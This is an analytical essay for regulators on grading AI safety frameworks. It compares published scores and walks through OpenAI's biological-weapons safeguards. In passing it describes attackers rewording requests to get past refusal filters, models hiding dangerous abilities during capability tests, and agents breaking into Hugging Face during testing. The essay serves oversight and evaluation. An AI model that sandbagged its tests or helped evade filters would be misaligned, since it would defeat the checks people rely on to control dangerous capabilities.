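Graders give a framework a letter from A to F on each criterion. A C means "notable areas for improvement" and a D means "major areas for improvement", so two sensible graders could easily differ. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest, among other things, a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, discuss their reasons and then grade again. Alaga and colleagues published only made-up grades, to illustrate the method.

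In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept from each kind of catastrophe, perhaps as a number of deaths. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 10% for barely acknowledging a topic, 25% for addressing it partially and 50% for addressing it moderately. It gets a lower score for writing "we may consider" than for writing "we will". The criteria fall into four groups (finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governance), and each group counts for a quarter of the total.

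The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold even if that threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model. A low score is decent evidence that a framework is inadequate, because no one can rely on a measure the company hasn't promised, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a framework is adequate.

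The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on nine companies and gave it to seven experts, who graded six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. The table compares the five companies whose frameworks appear in both studies.

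| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

### How far graders agree

The two studies put nine of the ten pairs of companies in the same order, differing only on Meta and Google DeepMind. Their results aren't fully independent, though, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence. A third assessment, AI Lab Watch, looked at safety practices more widely and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

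The studies disagree much more about how good the frameworks are. One gives a grade of 34%, which would fail most exams, while another gives a B−, which is a respectable pass. Part of the gap may come from timing, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version that Stelling and colleagues had graded. Most of it probably comes from the standard of comparison, because few AI companies do well when judged against a nuclear power station. A ranking doesn't give regulators the pass mark they need to accept or reject a framework.

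Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute reports how often its graders agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher scored most of the criteria and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and some of its averages are hard to explain from outside. For example, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D− for safety frameworks, although neither has published one. The institute explains that their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation, but DeepSeek got an F even though it works under the same regulation and has also published no framework.

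Small differences in judgment could reorder the middle of SaferAI's table, where six companies scored between 16% and 21%. A second grader might give one of the companies at 16% a score of 50% instead of 25% on a quarter of the criteria. If the criteria had equal weight, that company's total would rise by about six points, putting it above the other five.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured agreement on a related task. They asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for AI safety research out of five. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, they agreed with researchers outside their pair about which proposal was better only 53% of the time. Afterwards, counting only judgments the researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then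 kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and estimate human agreement on these at 77%. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the human choice 60% of the time, give or take about ten points.

Even on comparisons chosen for being clear, then, experts disagreed almost a quarter of the time. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and researchers make mistakes independently, 77% agreement means that each researcher picks the better one about 87% of the time, since

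0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77.

A single official would get roughly one easy comparison in eight wrong.

Research proposals aren't frameworks, so these figures are only a caution. A commenter on a LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and an official would spend much longer on a framework. Agreement probably also depends on the question. Two officials will nearly always agree on whether a framework mentions an internal audit, but may well disagree on whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

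The gain from discussion is useful for a regulator. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from the other pair, so the gain doesn't just reflect researchers giving in to the person they had just talked to. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which a conversation quickly fixes. This supports the Delphi method. A regulator could reasonably use an AI model to search a framework for missing topics, but a 60% score is a poor reason to let the model decide whether the framework is good enough.

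### OpenAI's framework on biological weapons

Grades for a whole document also don't show where it is weak. An official who wants to improve a framework has to trace one risk from the hazard to the person who makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the Midas Project accused the company of breaking, is a fair document to try the tests on. It is short and recent, and OpenAI wrote it for regulators. OpenAI also came second in both sets of grades, so its framework isn't an easy one to fault. The table follows one risk, that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon.

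| Part of the plan | Mark | What a regulator would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Specific | Which attackers and which routes to a weapon did you model, and what probabilities did you estimate? |
| Capability threshold | Vague | How much more often must novices succeed before you call the model's help "meaningful"? |
| Measurement | Vague | Which tests do you run, which scores count as crossing the threshold, and can you show that you chose those scores before seeing the results? |
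| Safeguard | Vague | Which safeguards must be working on the day you release a model that has crossed the threshold? |
| Evidence that the safeguard works | Missing | What share of expert attacks may get through, and what share did in your last test? |
| Action if the safeguard fails | Vague | What would make you withdraw a model that people are already using, and how fast could you do it? |
| Who may override | Missing | Who approved your last release, and did that person go against the safety group's advice? |

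**Hazard.** OpenAI defines severe harm in almost the same terms as California's law. It says it gives biological weapons priority over chemical, radiological and nuclear ones because they could do more harm. It also names the stages at which a model might help, from design to release. These details are specific enough to work with, although any other developer could use the same words. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of these harms, but it doesn't publish the estimates. Meta's framework goes further and, according to Stelling and colleagues, contains concrete scenarios of how each catastrophe could happen.

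**Capability threshold.** In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Tier 2, the middle of three risk tiers, when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021.

Fixing the year is a good decision. If ten successive models each raised a novice's chance of success by three percentage points, the total increase would be 30 points. A company that compared each model only with the latest alternatives might never notice that total, because no single increase would look alarming.

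OpenAI says its tier system "quantifies" capabilities, but the only quantity in the definition of Tier 2 is the year. The examples also overlap. A Tier 1 model may troubleshoot common problems and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, while a Tier 2 model enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting", so two reviewers could put the same model in different tiers.

A more serious gap is that the framework doesn't state what OpenAI must do when a model reaches Tier 2. Adding a numerical threshold wouldn't fix this. The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that xAI had adopted numerical thresholds without specifying how crossing one would trigger any safeguard.

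**Measurement.** OpenAI runs tests before release and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier. It then considers other evidence, such as attacks by experts, and makes "a holistic judgment". The framework names neither the tests nor the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life science research, does name several tests, including TroubleshootingBench and a set of virology problems. Keeping the tests out of the framework lets OpenAI replace one without formally amending the framework and justifying the change in public. This is useful because its tests go out of date quickly, but it leaves officials with no fixed test to hold OpenAI to.

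In this part of the framework, OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did so with hacking, announcing that test results and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out "critical" abilities in a new model. This is a good rule because a poor test leads to more caution instead of less. But the framework only describes it as something OpenAI has done, and it would be stronger as a promise about future models.

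**Safeguard.** In its framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that suit the model and the way it is released, but describes no safeguard designed for biology. It is more specific about preventing the theft of model weights, listing encryption, detailed logs and a requirement that several people approve access. These measures matter for biological weapons too, because a thief could run the model without its filters. OpenAI may have good reason to keep details of the filters from the public, since attackers would read them, but it has much less reason to keep them from a regulator.

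**Evidence that the safeguard works.** OpenAI promises to assess its safeguards and to write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. An official should ask for this document, the closest equivalent to a meat plant's validation file. But the framework doesn't define what result would be good enough, and OpenAI commits only that it "may" have outsiders attack the safeguards.

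OpenAI's older and longer policy doesn't fill the gap. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduces reports meant to show that safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, calls the types of safeguard "fine directions" but says "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

**Action if the safeguard fails.** OpenAI makes a firm promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until further measures reduce it enough. The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI doesn't define an acceptable level. After release, its teams will investigate incidents and "take action to mitigate and contain" them, but the framework doesn't mention restricting or withdrawing the model.

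**Who may override.** The framework names the legal entities responsible for complying with the law, but not the person who decides whether to release a model. For that, it refers to an appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lets the company's leadership approve or reject the recommendations of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove this power. But somebody has to make the final decision, and an advisory group can be wrong too. A more modest demand would be that leaders who reject the group's advice send the regulator their written reasons within a few days.

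Moving the override rule to another document may also have legal consequences. OpenAI designates the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the older policy, as its framework under California law. If OpenAI's leaders ignored the procedure in the older policy, California's Attorney General would first have to argue that a cross-reference makes that procedure part of the framework. In August 2026 OpenAI was also preparing a new version of the older policy, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

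European officials are better placed because, for them, the same document is only a public summary of a longer framework that the Code of Practice requires OpenAI to give to the AI Office. Some of the vague entries in the table may therefore be specific in the longer framework. OpenAI also promises to assess the adequacy of its framework at least once a year, so European and American officials could start by asking for the latest assessment.

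### Bacteria don't try again

A plant that cooks roast beef could fill in every row of that table, and it would base its cooking limit on the measured rate at which heat kills bacteria. A reader might look for an equivalent figure for an AI safeguard.

Suppose a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get dangerous help from a model. In food terms this is a 3-log reduction. But a bacterium that meets the heat can't change its approach, while an attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request. If every attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of success, someone who tries 1,000 times has a

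1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of getting through. The developer can lower this by banning the account after a few suspicious requests, and the attacker can raise it by learning from each failure. Once one person succeeds, others can copy the method, and the filter's 99.9% no longer applies to any of them.

Combining AI safeguards is also less predictable than combining food safety steps. If one cooking step kills 99% of the bacteria and the next kills 99% of the survivors, only one in 10,000 is left. Two filters that each stop 99% of attacks would do equally well if they failed independently. But a request disguised well enough to get past one filter may also get past the other, and in the worst case the second filter adds nothing. An official should therefore ask for a test of all the safeguards together rather than a separate figure for each.

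A capability test is also less trustworthy than a thermometer because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an AI model might hide dangerous abilities during it. OpenAI's framework treats this as a separate risk, loss of control. Its Tier 1 example is a model that may subtly underperform when told to, and at Tier 2 a model can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests. Such a model could make its biology results worthless. Meat plants can mostly analyse one hazard at a time, but an AI developer can't trust its measurements of one risk unless it has another under control.

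Even an honest model's score is hard to interpret, because solving written virology problems isn't the same as helping a novice succeed in a laboratory. The closest equivalent to a study of kill rates is a human uplift trial, the Future of Life Institute's term for a controlled experiment that measures how much a model improves what people can do. Researchers might give half the volunteers the model and the other half only ordinary tools, then ask everyone to do a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 5% succeeded without the model and 15% with it, the trial would need about 280 volunteers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting them and running the laboratory work could easily take months. By then the developer might have replaced the model, and people could still dispute whether the harmless task was similar enough to the real one.

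Food scientists can reuse their results for decades because *Salmonella* changes slowly, but AI developers don't keep the same framework for long. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since the models change too, but it can weaken the limits. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed in the original policy to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cite what competitors do. Meat plants can't undercook beef to match a competitor, because the government sets the same 6.5-log standard for all of them.

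### Which steps still work for AI

HACCP's most useful part, a numerical limit that scientists have tied to a known reduction in harm, is thus the part that transfers worst. The first half of validation, scientific support for the control, is weak for the same reason. A regulator can still require a clear limit that officials can check, such as "no more than two of 500 expert attacks may succeed." But officials should treat it as a minimum standard of care, not as proof of safety, because nobody knows how much danger two successes represent.

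The second half of validation, testing the control on the company's premises, works well for AI. A developer can attack its own safeguards thousands of times before release, and an outsider can repeat the attacks on the same version. Records, monitoring, written procedures and regular audits also need little adaptation. None of them depends on knowing the true probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI's missing risk tiers, for example, were easy to count.

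Process safety management (PSM) is generally a better guide than HACCP, because chemical engineers also have to control rare disasters without a universal numerical limit. The PSM rule makes employers assess a technical change, such as a new chemical or a different pump, before they make it. Applied to AI, this would mean reviewing the safeguards whenever a developer retrained a model or gave it new tools. A yearly reassessment like a meat plant's would be too slow. OpenAI does something similar when it updates a model, but with lighter tests. It also checks every six months whether to update a model's full safety report. This check is looser, since OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, and people may keep using the old model for much longer than that. The regulator should also require a review when a developer changes a threshold,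 because an AI company can change its own safety limits as well as its models.

PSM's outside standard, recognised good engineering practice, applies only partly to AI because the industry is so small and young. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted just 12 companies with published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues offer a partial substitute. They added up the best score any company achieved on each criterion and found that a hypothetical company that copied every leading practice would score 54%, three times the median.

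A company that copied the best of its competitors' practices would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas they may still have to invent methods for analysing AI risk. A regulator could therefore be strict about governance now. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Banks have had both for years, so a developer would struggle to argue that nobody knows how to set them up. On risk analysis, matching the best competitor would still leave a company with a poor framework.

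AI has had few accidents, so hazard lists that depend on past cases, such as the guide FSIS gives its inspectors, are less useful for it. A chemical plant's hazard analysis suits AI better because the team asks what could go wrong at each point, even if it has never happened. AI developers are particularly weak at this, with low scores for finding new kinds of risk.

A critical control point must come before the harm can happen, as cooking beef in a meat plant comes before anybody can eat it. Much of OpenAI's framework is organised around the decision to release a model, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any release. Developers therefore need an earlier control point, such as the moment when a model first gets tools or a connection to the internet.

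Corrective action depends on how the company distributes the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours. If it has published the weights, anyone may have a copy and the developer can't get them back, so the evidence of safety has to be convincing before release.
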